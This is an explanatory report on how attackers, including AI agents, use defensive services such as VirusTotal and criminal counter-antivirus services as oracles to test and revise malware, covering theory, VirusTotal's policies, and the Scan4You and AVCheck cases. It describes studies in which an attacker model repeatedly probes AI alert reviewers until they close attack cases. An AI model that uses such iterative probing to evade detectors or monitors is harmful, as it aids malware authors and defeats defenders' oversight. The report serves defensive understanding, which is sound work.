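# Defensive services as test oracles for autonomous AI attackers: evidence, monitoring and limits on access

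## How a defensive service can inform an attacker

A defensive service is a product or online interface that assesses whether something is harmful. Antivirus scanners check files, content-moderation services check messages and images, and fraud detectors check payments. Customers often use such a service through an API, which lets one program send a request to another and receive an answer. Each submission is called a query. Some services return a verdict, which is a yes or no. Others return a score, such as a probability of harm or the number of antivirus engines that flagged a file.

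Customers want these answers for protection, but they are just as useful to someone who wrote a harmful file and wants to know whether it will get through. That person can submit a draft, read the answer, revise the file and submit it again, without ever seeing how the detector works inside. An oracle is a system that outsiders can use in this way, learning how it decides from its answers alone. The problem does not depend on AI attackers, and researchers were already studying it with spam filters in 2005. But an AI agent, a language model that runs in a loop with tools and little or no human direction, could now repeat the same cycle without a person involved. How much progress it could make depends first on how much it can learn from each answer.

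### How much one answer tells

A detector can be treated as a function f that takes an item x, such as a file or a payment, and returns f(x) = 1 for "harmful" or f(x) = 0 for "harmless". *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) uses this convention in its survey of attacks on learning systems. It calls an attack "exploratory" if the attacker doesn't interfere with the detector's training and only sends it items, possibly observing its decisions. Using a defensive service as an oracle is an exploratory attack.

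A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Since f(x) has only two possible values, a verdict can never carry more than one bit, and it usually carries less. If the person asking gives "harmful" a probability p before sending the query, the average information in the verdict is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A verdict gives one bit of information on average at p = 0.5. At p = 0.99 it gives only about 0.08 bits, because an asker who was nearly certain that a draft would fail learns very little from hearing that it did. A run of q verdicts can distinguish at most 2^q possibilities. Twenty verdicts could therefore pick out one possibility from about a million, but only if the asker made both answers to every question equally likely, which is hard to do against an unfamiliar detector.

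A score can carry more information than a verdict. An answer with k possible values can carry up to log₂ k bits, so a count of how many of 70 antivirus engines flag a file, which has 71 possible values, can carry a little over six. A service that lists each engine's answer separately can carry up to 70 bits, though the real figure must be far lower because the engines agree so often. Scores also let an attacker rank drafts that receive the same verdict, such as two "harmful" drafts that score 0.97 and 0.81. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) distinguishes "score-based" attackers, who see the detector's confidence, from "decision-based" attackers, who see only the final label.

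### Lowd and Meek's question

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked what an attacker could learn about a detector by experiment. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker knew the detector perfectly, which they thought unrealistic. Their attacker starts with one item that the detector flags and one that it passes, and can ask for a verdict on any other. A cost function, a(x), measures how much worse an item serves the attacker's purpose than the ideal one would. For a spammer, the ideal is the most persuasive sales pitch, and each altered word makes it a little less persuasive. The attacker wants the item with the lowest a(x) among those the detector passes, where f(x) = 0. Lowd and Meek asked whether a reasonable number of queries will always be enough to find that item or one nearly as good. By "reasonable" they meant that the number grows no faster than a fixed power of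 the size of the problem, which rules out, for instance, a number that doubles with every feature the detector uses.

Whether the task is feasible depends on the detector. Lowd and Meek proved that it is feasible against linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature of an item and compare the total with a threshold, as many spam filters of the time did. If the features are continuous, the attacker can get as close as desired to the lowest-cost item that passes. If each feature is either present or absent and all changes cost the same, the attacker is guaranteed only an item with at most twice the minimum cost.

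This guarantee does not extend to detectors in general. Lowd and Meek give the counterexample of a detector that passes only two items in the whole space, when the attacker already has the less useful one. The attacker can find the other only by a lucky guess or an exhaustive search. It can predict the detector's verdict on nearly every query, so it learns almost nothing from most of them.

Lowd and Meek also trained two linear spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand, and simulated 1,000 attempts for each pairing of a filter with a list of words the attacker could use. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000 across the pairings, and the worst single attempt took almost 6.5 million. In over half the attempts, the cost of the disguised message was no more than 17% above the theoretical minimum. These figures exclude attempts that never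 got started, which were 16.3% of those against one filter and 27.6% against the other. The query counts are probably higher than an attacker would need, since Lowd and Meek designed their algorithms to be easy to analyse and noted that knowledge of the domain would reduce the counts considerably.

Later theory mostly strengthened the attacker's position. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended the feasibility result to a broader family of detectors and showed that an attacker can evade them without mapping the decision boundary. For some detectors, mapping the whole boundary takes exponentially many queries, but finding one good item that passes does not. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports a more general result by Vorobeychik and Li that if an algorithm can learn a classifier efficiently, an attacker can reverse engineer it efficiently.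 This is a problem for defenders because they train most of their detectors. Vorobeychik and Li also found that a defender can change this result by adding randomness to the answers, to a degree that depends on how the defender adds it.

The simulated spammer of 2005 had other advantages, since the filter never changed, its verdicts were free, and nobody monitored the account. Lowd and Meek recognized this and ended with a list of open questions, including what an attacker could do when test queries are prohibitively expensive, and whether a method that defeats a filter today would still be useful after the defender retrains it.

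### Six properties that decide how much a service helps

Those questions concern the service around the detector more than the detector's mathematics. Six properties of a service matter most: how detailed its answers are, how quickly they arrive, what a query costs, whether the defender keeps submissions and learns from them, whether anyone can trace the account, and how closely the service's detector matches the one the target uses.

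Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, measured how the detail in a commercial prediction service's answers affects the number of queries needed to copy a model. They used models trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. When answers included confidence scores, between 650 and 4,013 queries were enough to reproduce the models they tried on Amazon's service and on that of a smaller company, BigML. With labels only, the obvious countermeasure, copying took up to 100 times as many queries but still produced models that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, includes hiding confidence values among the recommended controls in its *Input threats* guidance, because many attacks rely on detailed output. Hiding these values is useful, but mainly when something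 else limits the number of queries an attacker can make.

The faster a service responds, the more rounds of testing an attacker can fit into a day. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, Amazon's service took about a tenth of a second per query and BigML's about half a second, and waiting for responses accounted for most of the running time. The longest run, of 4,013 queries, took 35 minutes. A defender can delay the answer or withhold it. In *Facebook Immune System* (2011), Facebook engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla described the contest with spammers and phishers as a cycle in which the attacker strikes, the defender detects the attack and responds, and the attacker eventually notices and changes the method. Facebook tried to prolong the stage before the attacker notices. For example, messages from a suspected phishing account could appear as sent to the account's user but stay hidden from the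 intended victims. Delays also affect honest users, however. When a check had to finish before a user's action could go through, Facebook kept it under 50 milliseconds so that the site would feel responsive.

Being flagged may often be a greater obstacle to an attacker than the price of queries. At Google's 2016 minimum charge of $0.50 per 1,000 predictions, even Tramèr and colleagues' longest run would have cost about two dollars. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critical review of research on evasion, objects that attack papers commonly give flagged queries no more weight than those that pass. In a working security system, a flagged query can lead to rate limits (caps on how many queries an account may make), a block or a human investigation. The review discusses work by Debenedetti and colleagues, who redesigned known attacks to trigger the detector as rarely as possible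 and reduced the number of flagged queries to a few hundred, which the review argues is still plenty to alert a defender.

The defender can also learn from a submission. Anyone who tests new malware on a service that keeps submitted files gives away a sample before using it. VirusTotal, a public scanner that runs files past many antivirus engines, shares what it receives with security companies. Stein and colleagues named knowledge of patterns across the whole site and reports from users as Facebook's two advantages over attackers. They also thought that learning quickly mattered more than learning perfectly. In their example, a detector that wrongly flags 2% of harmless cases today, when an attack has reached 1,000 users, is better than one that wrongly flags 1% tomorrow, when it has reached 100,000. If the defender retrains that fast, the answers an attacker got last week lose their value,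 which is relevant to the question that Lowd and Meek left open.

All this assumes that the defender can tell who is sending the queries. Facebook's attackers created fake accounts in parallel to get around the limits on each one, so a per-account cap restrained them only to the extent that new accounts were hard to get. Stein and colleagues therefore assessed the value of a fake account over its whole life and aimed to catch it early, before it was worth the effort of creating. An attacker who needs few queries is harder to notice. MITRE's *Verify Attack*, an entry in a catalogue of attacker behaviour from a US non-profit research organisation, notes that an attacker may only want to confirm that something works before using it elsewhere, and that this can take very few queries. Query-pattern monitoring, which judges a query together with earlier related ones, then has little evidence to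 work with.

Finally, an attacker who wants to evade the target's detector g but can query only f learns something useful to the extent that f and g agree. They often do. NIST cites several studies in which models trained by different people for the same task had overlapping boundaries between classes, so an item that fools one has a fair chance of fooling another. The overlap is greater where products share a component, and MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* warns that many systems now rely on the same underlying models and so have the same weaknesses. The closest match is a copy of the target's own detector that the attacker runs offline. The defender sees no queries to this copy, which is why MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), the wider catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes offline preparation as difficult to mitigate. However, the copy becomes outdated as soon as the defender updates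 the original.

### What changes when the tester is an AI agent

Automation itself is old. Tramèr and colleagues used ordinary scripts, which can already run as fast as the service allows and without a break. But a script can't exercise judgement about the item itself. NIST notes that in security an altered item must still do its job, since a program has to run and a message has to make sense, and that methods from image research often produce items that fail this test. Until recently a person had to do that part of the work, and people tend to do as little of it as they can. NIST describes a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues went through 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 that someone had deliberately altered, all by fairly simple means and none with the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

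An AI agent can both query the service and revise the attack. It can repeat work that used to need a person's attention as tirelessly as a script, so each attempt takes some computing time instead of an hour of skilled labour. Computing time still costs money, and in one of the experiments described below, the researchers' budget ran out after 28 cases.

*CoER* (2026), a paper on defending AI agents against hidden instructions in the material they read, measured how much an automated attacker gains from feedback. A trained attacker model with at most three tries per task succeeded in 38.75% of 1,187 trials when it could see its earlier attempts and their effects. Without any feedback, it succeeded in 29.57%. Feedback therefore accounted for about a quarter of the successes, and the attacker got the rest from what it already knew. The feedback included traces of what the target did, so verdicts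 alone would probably add less.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) comes closer to the case of a defensive service. A language model reviewed security alerts and decided which cases to close as harmless, while an attacker model saw only the verdict and could try again. The weaker of two reviewing models, flash-lite, wrongly closed 19 of 46 attack cases before the attacker had done anything. The attacker got 22% of the remaining 27 closed on its first try and 56% within eight tries. Google's stronger Gemini 4 had correctly left 24 cases open, and the attacker got 17% of these closed on its first try and no more within four tries. The samples are small and the stronger model faced half as many tries, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that repeated tries help an attacker much more against an erratic detector than against a consistent one.

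A verdict gives an AI agent at most one bit of information, the same as it gives a person or a script, and the agent can't see scores that the service hides. An agent that knows the field well may get closer to one bit per query, because it wastes fewer queries on questions whose answers it could predict. Its patience helps most against a service that is cheap, quick and anonymous. Where any flagged query may lose the attacker an account or give the defender a sample, more attempts also leave more evidence. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* notes that its own attacker's repeated probing is noisy and that defenders can treat the noise as a signal.

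## VirusTotal, a public scanner that shares what it receives

VirusTotal is the best-known multi-engine scanner, a service that checks a file or web address with many antivirus products at once. The Spanish security company Hispasec launched it in 2004, and Google bought it in 2012. It is useful to attackers because it is free, fast and detailed. But it shares every public submission with antivirus companies, which should make it a poor place to test malware. Some attackers, including government-linked groups, have tested there anyway.

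### What happens to a submitted file

People can submit a file through VirusTotal's website, a desktop program, a browser extension or the API. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists then inspect the file, along with many other tools. Some of those tools are sandboxes, isolated computers that run the file and record what it does.

The submitter gets a report that lists each engine's result separately, usually with the engine's name for the threat. In a report that VirusTotal uses as an example, 21 of 76 engines flagged a ZIP archive, 45 did not, and ten could not handle that type of file. The antivirus companies and VirusTotal's community of users also receive the results, and users can comment on the file and vote on whether it is harmful.

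VirusTotal also shares the file itself. Under its *Terms of Service* (2021), antivirus companies and other security partners get each sample immediately and use the results to improve their products. VirusTotal forwards malware to the companies whose engines missed it, so a harmful draft that evades an engine may soon reach the people who maintain that engine. Paying customers can search the collection and download files to study. Submitters can't count on withdrawing a file, because the terms give VirusTotal an irrevocable licence to distribute it and samples generally stay in the collection.

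A file's report can change after the first scan. VirusTotal updates its engines as antivirus companies release new signatures, the patterns that identify known malware. In June 2017, 3 of 39 engines on another multi-engine scanner flagged a newly discovered file, and four days later 34 of 61 engines on VirusTotal did. The two services used different sets of engines, but a gap that wide suggests most of the companies had started detecting the file in those four days.

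### Hash lookups, public uploads and private scans

Users can check a file on VirusTotal without uploading it. The user's computer calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and VirusTotal returns its existing report on the file with that hash. This works well for checking a common program after downloading it. It gives a malware developer almost no information about a new file, because any change to a file gives it a new hash, and VirusTotal has no report on a file that nobody has submitted. To get verdicts on a new draft, the developer has to upload it, which also gives the antivirus companies a copy.

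Attackers can still use a lookup to learn whether someone has found their malware. *Spotting the Red Team on VirusTotal!* (Mertens, 2021) warns that attackers watch the service for activity involving their files, so the first victim to upload a suspicious file may alert whoever made it. Mertens, an incident handler at the SANS Internet Storm Center, advises defenders to look up the hash first and to treat anything they upload as public. Some honest users therefore have good reasons not to upload files.

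VirusTotal sells private scanning to organisations that can't share a file. According to VirusTotal's *Private Scanning*, the file never leaves VirusTotal's systems, nobody outside the customer's organisation sees the report, and both are deleted after a set period, usually 24 hours. Private scans don't include antivirus verdicts. According to *Private Files*, VirusTotal's reference page for programmers, the record of a private file has no fields for engine results because the engines never run on it. The customer still gets sandbox results and matches with detection rules contributed by other users, so a private scan can indicate that a file is harmful, but not whether a particular antivirus product would flag it. Private scanning is also slow, since the sandbox stage takes between 4 and 15 minutes.

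| | Hash lookup | Public upload | Private scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user sends | A fingerprint of the file | The file | The file |
| Antivirus verdicts | Only if VirusTotal already has a report | Yes | No |
| Who else can get the file | Nobody, from the lookup alone | Antivirus companies and premium customers | Nobody outside the customer's organisation |
| Price | Free within a quota | Free within a quota | Paid |

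Neither the public service nor private scanning gives a customer both verdicts and secrecy. VirusTotal Monitor, a separate product for software developers, comes closer. It is meant to catch false positives, cases where an engine wrongly flags a harmless program. VirusTotal stores the developer's files privately, scans them periodically with the latest signatures, and shares a file only if an engine flags it, and then only with the company behind that engine. A malware author who gained access to Monitor would therefore still reveal each flagged draft to the company whose engine flagged it. But this limited sharing is a weaker deterrent than the sharing on the public service, so more depends on whom VirusTotal accepts as a developer.

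### Quotas and the premium tier

A free account on the public API allows 4 requests a minute and 500 a day, according to VirusTotal's *Public vs Premium API*. A program sending 4 requests a minute would use up the daily allowance in about two hours. Tramèr and colleagues' longest run, of 4,013 queries, would take just over eight days at 500 a day. VirusTotal also forbids users from registering several accounts to get round the limits.

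Other conditions protect VirusTotal's relationship with the antivirus industry. Customers can't build the free API into commercial products or use it in business processes that contribute no new files. VirusTotal's *Getting started* says that anyone who uses the service as a substitute for antivirus software, or in a project that may harm the industry, will be banned immediately and permanently. The terms of service prohibit illegal use and the use of VirusTotal to test antivirus products. They allow VirusTotal to monitor users for violations but don't require it to.

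Premium customers negotiate their own limits and, more importantly, can see more than free users. A free API user mostly learns about files they already have. An older VirusTotal comparison, *What is the difference between the public API and the private API*, lists queries by hash as the only kind of search in the free tier. Premium customers can search everyone's submissions, for instance for all samples that more than ten engines detect. They can download the files and see when each one first arrived, under what names, and from which countries. They can also write rules that describe a kind of file and get an alert whenever a new submission matches. An investigator can use these tools to follow a stranger's malware from one version to the next.

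### What Dixon found in the submissions

Brandon Dixon, an independent security researcher, showed in 2014 how much such an investigator could see. Dixon had spent years studying the metadata of VirusTotal submissions, the information recorded about each upload rather than the file's contents. According to Security Affairs' *Analyze VirusTotal Metadata to profile hackers*, Dixon wrote an algorithm that used patterns in these records to identify clusters of files belonging to the same group.

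Several of the clusters came from known hacking groups, at least two of which had links to governments. One was Comment Crew, which the security company Mandiant had connected to the Chinese military. The antivirus company Kaspersky Lab had counted more than 350 high-profile victims of another group, NetTraveler, in 40 countries, and believed that the group operated from China. Dixon also identified submissions from a group thought to be in Iran. Dixon had not expected a state to test on a public system.

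The groups used VirusTotal to test their malware as they developed it. Over weeks and months, Dixon watched them revise it while fewer and fewer engines flagged it. Some groups also resubmitted old malware to see how many engines still caught it. In the three months that Dixon followed Comment Crew, its programmers rewrote every line of their malware's installation routine and added and removed functions. They also made mistakes, including a change that stopped the malware from working.

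These drafts showed Dixon more about the attackers than they presumably intended. In some cases Dixon could predict when a group might launch its attack. Dixon also learned of some victims, because people who found the tested code on a computer submitted it to VirusTotal.

Dixon's study shows that capable groups tested malware on VirusTotal, but not how common this was. The method could find only groups whose submissions left a recognisable pattern, so it may have missed more careful testers. Publishing the study may also have changed the behaviour it described. Engadget's *Hackers are using Google's antivirus tool to test their attacks* suggested at the time that the less clever groups might start to hide their activities, while Google and the antivirus companies might get better at spotting them.

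Later researchers looked for the same abuse on a larger scale, though only for Android malware. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2016), in *Android malware development on public malware scanning platforms*, suspected that malware writers were testing their work among the innocent users of services like VirusTotal. They searched millions of submissions for the series of related versions that a developer leaves by testing and revising. A poster on the project, *Detecting Android Malware Development on Public Malware Scanning Platforms* (Huang and Zhu, 2017), reports results on both the evasive submissions and the distribution of the people behind them.

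*A Large-Scale Study of Android Malware Development Phenomenon* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), the journal version, appears to be the most recent published measurement. It predates AI agents capable of this kind of work. There seems to be no public estimate of how much malware testing takes place on VirusTotal in 2026, or of how much of it AI agents do, though VirusTotal could estimate both from its own records.

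### Does sharing deter testers?

Sharing can hurt an author who tests malware on VirusTotal. An antivirus company can use the sample to block the malware before the author deploys it, and an investigator can connect drafts of the malware and learn who is behind them.

People who study VirusTotal's collection can learn a lot from it, which makes the second danger easy to demonstrate. Mertens found a malicious macro that seemed to belong to a red-team exercise, in which a company hires security specialists to attack its own systems. The file contained the specialists' web domain, the addresses they used for the attack and details of the client's internal network. Le Blond, Gilbert and colleagues collected malicious documents that people had uploaded over one year and inferred the attackers' targets from the text, which uncovered attacks on two ethnic groups.

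The same kind of inference can expose defenders. The news site Krebs on Security looked at the other submissions of a user who had uploaded a suspicious backdoor and concluded that the account probably belonged to IT staff at a division of the US Commerce Department.

The first danger, losing the malware to the antivirus companies, depends on whether anyone acts on the sample in time. Nobody did so with LeakerLocker, an Android ransomware program. The first known sample reached VirusTotal in November 2016, but security experts did not find the program spreading widely until July 2017. The antivirus industry had access to the sample for eight months without recognising it as the start of an outbreak. The groups in Dixon's study also tested their files for months where the industry could see them. Fewer and fewer engines flagged the files, and some of the malware went on to reach victims.

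An attacker can therefore still test files on VirusTotal, but sharing adds a risk of getting caught later. The risk is serious for a group that needs its malware and identity to stay secret for years, and Comment Crew seems to have misjudged it. It is smaller for someone who expects to use a file briefly and then discard it. At least some criminals take the risk seriously enough to pay for counter-antivirus services, which offer similar scans and promise not to share the files.

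Defenders could make sharing a stronger deterrent by responding to submissions faster. The LeakerLocker sample was available from the start, but no person or program picked it out at the time. Huang and colleagues address this by searching for a developer's trail of related drafts, which may stand out before any single file in it does.

### Why a clean report may not hold elsewhere

Another problem for a tester who gets a clean report is that VirusTotal's engines aren't quite the same as the products the intended victims run. In the previous section's terms, VirusTotal lets the attacker query f, but the attacker cares about g.

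The engines on VirusTotal are mostly command-line versions, which examine a file and report on it. The product on a customer's computer often does more, such as watching how a program behaves after it starts or blocking its network connections with a firewall. A file that passes the scan can therefore still be detected or blocked on a real machine.

Each antivirus company also chooses how aggressively its engine on VirusTotal flags files, and that setting may differ from the default in the product it sells. Some engines come from products that guard the edge of a corporate network, where false alarms bother people less, and these tend to be stricter than desktop software. A company can also withhold a detection from public scanners so that its customers have protection that a malware author can't see. An attacker whose file passes on VirusTotal may then be caught by the product itself, though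 outsiders can't know how often companies withhold detections.

Another reason the number of engines that flag a file is a poor guide is that some engines have far more users than others. Five popular products that detect a file may protect more people than 30 obscure ones. An attacker who lowers the count from 40 to 10 has gained little if most victims have those 10 installed.

All of this makes the results noisier but not worthless. A company's command-line engine and desktop product have much in common, and a draft that 40 engines flag on VirusTotal will probably be detected elsewhere too. An attacker can therefore rely more on a report that flags a draft than on one that doesn't. VirusTotal similarly warns its legitimate users that a report with no detections does not guarantee that a file is safe.

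### Opening the service to AI agents

In 2026 VirusTotal made automated access easier, mainly because AI agents have become a target. Many agents can install skills, small packages of instructions and code that give them new abilities, and strangers write most of these packages. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on an analysis of 35,878 skills that people had submitted to the service. VirusTotal classed 6,637 of them, about 18%, as malicious. People may be more likely to submit a skill they distrust, so the share among all skills could be lower. The checking has to be automatic at this volume, because one person spending ten minutes on each skill would need about three years of full-time work to read them all. In February the total was only about 3,000.

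In an April 2026 blog post, *VirusTotal Inside the Agent Loop*, VirusTotal explained that it was giving agents direct access so that they would check a file before using it, and a person would not have to check afterwards. The post introduced a new API for agents, VTAI, which returns shorter reports than the standard API and gives each agent its own identity and audit trail. It also described two experimental plug-ins. One automatically submits programs the agent comes across, but never text or source code, so that the community can analyse possible new malware. Everyone else's protection depends on the samples that automated users like these supply.

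VirusTotal allows each agent or account 60 queries a minute and 1,000 a day, which is 15 times the per-minute rate of the older public API and twice its daily total. Uploads of new files don't count as queries and have their own limit of 20 a minute and 500 a day. As on the public API, users may not create extra identities to get round the limits, and VirusTotal shares what they upload with its community and partners.

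Under the May 2026 version of VirusTotal's agent instructions, *VTAI*, an agent could register without an existing account or credentials. It supplied a contact address and the name of a responsible person, and received a token that "maps directly to your agent's reputation". Agents that connect through the hosted service now sign in with a Google account. Such an audit trail helps an investigator a great deal if an agent keeps one identity, but much less if it can easily obtain another.

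VirusTotal made its upload instructions for agents stricter during the year. In May, it told agents to upload any new sample they encountered. Its current guidance is that an agent should upload a file only when its user explicitly asks, and that a missing report or a suspicious file does not count as permission. The change protects users whose agents might otherwise publish private documents, but it does not stop an attacker, who can give the agent permission.

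In February 2026, Google also made its own AI assistant generally available to paying enterprise customers, who can use it to summarise private scans (Google Threat Intelligence, *Agentic General Availability (GA), now accessible from Private Scanning reports*, 2026). Those scans contain no antivirus verdicts, so customers with the assistant must still choose between verdicts and secrecy.

VirusTotal's public statements on agents this year treat them mainly as users who need protection. The same safeguards apply to an agent testing malware as to a person: a quota, a ban on multiple accounts, and the sharing of every uploaded file with antivirus companies. An agent could revise and resubmit a draft far more often than Comment Crew's programmers did, up to 500 times a day under one identity. Each upload would also give the antivirus companies another sample and investigators more evidence for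 tracing the attacker.

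## Criminal testing services and rented security products

VirusTotal scans files for free, but criminals have paid counter-antivirus services for similar scans since at least 2009 because those services keep the scans secret. These payments are the strongest evidence that attackers value the verdicts. People may submit files to a free service out of habit or curiosity, but they rarely pay for answers they don't intend to use.

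Most of what outsiders know about this trade comes from police and prosecutors. Scan4You is the best documented service, because the US prosecution of its operators made public its prices, some of its customers' crimes and the operators' private messages.

### What Scan4You sold

Ruslans Bondars, who lived in Riga, created Scan4You and ran it with a childhood friend, Jurijs Martisevs, from at least 2009 until 2016. Customers uploaded a file to learn which of about 30 security products flagged it. Each scan cost 15 cents, according to The Daily Beast's report on Martisevs's guilty plea, *Russian Pleads Guilty to Aiding Massive Hacks in U.S*. Customers could also check whether security products would flag a web address.

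In *United States of America v. Ruslans Bondars* (Diaz, 2020), a federal appeals court upheld Bondars's conviction and identified anonymity as the key feature of the service. Bondars and Martisevs promised users not to share information about uploaded files with the antivirus industry. They advertised on hacking forums, and their own website carried advertisements for malware.

Martisevs admitted that Scan4You had served thousands of users and scanned millions of malicious files. The antivirus company Trend Micro, which followed the service for years, estimated that it could have earned up to $15,000 a month in 2013, or 100,000 scans a month at 15 cents each. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* describes the business as neither easy nor lucrative, and reports that other kinds of online fraud paid far better. Several competitors advertised on the same forums, which probably kept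 prices close to the cost of running the scans, so the low price is a poor guide to what a verdict was worth to the buyer.

In November 2013, hackers submitted versions of a card-stealing program to the service four times over two weeks, then deployed it at a US retailer on the weekend after Thanksgiving. They stole about 40 million card numbers and some 70 million addresses, phone numbers and other personal details. The retailer spent about $292 million as a result. Prosecutors did not name the retailer, but The Daily Beast noted that the timing and description match the breach at Target.

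At the advertised price, four scans would have cost 60 cents. The small number of queries is a bigger problem for defenders than the low price. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer needed thousands of queries because it knew almost nothing about the filter except its verdicts. The retail hackers understood their own program, and each scan gave them about 30 verdicts. VirusTotal's daily quota of 500 requests would not have slowed them down, and a defender who looked only for heavy use would not have noticed them.

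Another customer, the developer of a toolkit for stealing from bank accounts called Citadel, connected the toolkit to Scan4You through an API so that its users could scan their files without visiting the website. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service "Scan4you" Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, Citadel infected more than 11 million computers and led to over $500 million in fraud losses. Software could therefore submit malware and collect the verdicts years before AI agents existed, though a person presumably still had to decide what to change.

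These losses can't be attributed to the scans alone, because testing was only one step in the crimes and the same people might have succeeded with untested malware. But they were experienced criminals with a lot to gain, and they chose to spend time and money testing their malware before using it.

### How private the scans were

A counter-antivirus service must run genuine security products for its verdicts to be useful, which makes its promise of secrecy hard to keep. Despite Scan4You's assurances, Trend Micro could follow its users' checks of web addresses and domains because they reached Trend Micro's web reputation system, which rates how trustworthy sites are. Trend Micro could see, for instance, that use of Scan4You fell between autumn 2013 and about April 2016. It could not see uploaded files this way, so the customers' malware may well have stayed private.

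Trend Micro also gave the FBI information about Scan4You, and the company's role in the investigation became an issue at Bondars's trial. An FBI agent testified that court orders and the contents of email accounts had revealed Bondars's connection to the service. Under cross-examination, the agent conceded that he "may have" relied on information from Trend Micro. Bondars alleged that the company had obtained this information by improperly entering Scan4You's administration page. The judge let the defence question the agent at length about this, but did not let it suggest that the FBI had broken the law by using the information.

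### The convictions

Martisevs lived in Moscow, where US prosecutors couldn't reach him. In April 2017 he took a train into Latvia, and police arrested him at the border. The Russian government protested the arrest as a kidnapping, but Latvia extradited both men. Martisevs pleaded guilty in March 2018 to conspiracy and to aiding and abetting computer intrusion. The Daily Beast expected his plea agreement to limit his prison term to 30 months.

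On 16 May 2018, after a five-day trial, a jury convicted Bondars of conspiracy to commit computer intrusions, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and aiding and abetting computer intrusions, but acquitted him of aiding and abetting wire fraud. The judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison and put the total loss at $20.5 billion. That is many times the combined losses from Citadel and the retail breach, and the Justice Department's announcement does not break the figure down.

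On appeal, Bondars argued that he had built a legitimate service, had never communicated directly with its customers and didn't know what any of them planned. The argument needs an answer because anyone who runs a multi-engine scanner will have some customers with bad intentions, as Google surely does on VirusTotal. Diaz answered it by pointing to how the two men ran the business. They had marketed it to hackers, used it to develop their own malware and hidden behind aliases. In their messages, they discussed the arrest of a Scan4You partner in Britain and whether to scale back. Martisevs once sent Bondars an article about criminal services that described Scan4You as perhaps the best-known counter-antivirus service, and commented that the article had exposed them.

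Diaz compared the case to that of a man who sold blank plastic cards that other people turned into counterfeit credit cards. The cards were legal, but nobody would have bought them except to commit fraud, so a court inferred in 1985 that the seller intended the fraud. The judges used the same reasoning to uphold Bondars's conviction in January 2020. Their opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, and it does not make private scanning a crime in itself. The kinds of evidence that counted against Bondars would look very different for a company that scans confidential files for honest customers.

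Britain's National Crime Agency also worked with Trend Micro for several years on a case that ended in the conviction of another counter-antivirus operator (Trend Micro, 2018).

### The seizure of AVCheck

By 2025, AVCheck was one of the largest counter-antivirus services in the world. Its operators advertised a high-speed checker for files, domains and IP addresses that would not alert antivirus companies, according to TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware*. On 27 May 2025, police took AVCheck offline and seized four internet domains and the server behind them. The Hacker News (2025) reported that one of the domains was AVCheck's own and the others belonged to crypting services, which make malware harder for antivirus products to recognise. Investigators found links between AVCheck's administrators and these services, according to Tech Monitor,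 so the same people may have earned money from both disguising malware and checking the result.

The United States, the Netherlands and Finland led the seizure of AVCheck, with France, Germany and Denmark also taking part and Ukraine and Portugal providing support. The seizure was part of Operation Endgame, an international campaign against the services that malware criminals depend on. CyberScoop's *Top counter antivirus service disrupted in global takedown* (2025) counted it as the fourth major action against malware operations within a week. One reason Dutch police included AVCheck was that suspects in their other Endgame cases commonly used such services, according to the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline*.

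Before the seizure, investigators made undercover purchases from the sites, analysed what they received, and concluded that the operators had designed the services for crime. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* bases this account on the affidavit that supported the seizure. The purchases provided evidence of what the services were for, the same issue that had decided Bondars's appeal.

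Email addresses and other data also connected the services to known ransomware groups, which lock organisations' files and demand payment. Prosecutors alleged that these groups had attacked victims in the United States, including the Houston area, and abroad. The evidence shows that serious criminals were among the customers, but prosecutors did not publicly name the groups or say what share of AVCheck's customers belonged to them.

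Police also obtained AVCheck's user database, which contained usernames, email addresses and payment details. *Operation Endgame* (Pandagle, 2025) reports that they got in by exploiting the administrators' mistakes. Customers who had avoided VirusTotal to keep their malware away from antivirus companies had therefore left account and payment records that police now held. Some of those details were probably false or hard to trace, but SecurityWeek's *Counter Antivirus Service AVCheck Shut Down by Law Enforcement* reports that the database helped link the use of AVCheck to ransomware groups, so at least some customers had been careless.

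Before the shutdown, police put up a fake login page that warned users of the legal risks. Dutch police said it was meant to confront and deter them. The police also worked with antivirus companies through Project Melissa, a Dutch partnership between public bodies and industry, because counter-antivirus services misuse those companies' products.

In an interview for heise online's *Operation Endgame*, the antivirus expert Andreas Marx said that AVCheck, unlike VirusTotal, served only to keep malware undetected for as long as possible. The two services may run mostly the same engines, so the difference between them is who sees the results.

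### After the seizure

On the evening of Sunday 11 January 2026, Dutch military police arrested a 33-year-old man at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport on suspicion of operating AVCheck. The date is inferred from Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026), published the following Friday. According to SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands*, the suspect had given up his Dutch residency registration and moved to the United Arab Emirates around the time of the seizure, and police arrested him when he returned.

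Data from AVCheck's servers had led investigators to the suspect and to two Amsterdam companies that allegedly helped run the service. Hackread's *Dutch Police Arrest 33-Year-Old Suspect Linked to AVCheck Malware Network* adds that police took his phones and computers and were searching them for links to other hacking groups. The authorities did not name him. No public report of a trial or verdict seems to have appeared since, so the allegations against him remain unproven.

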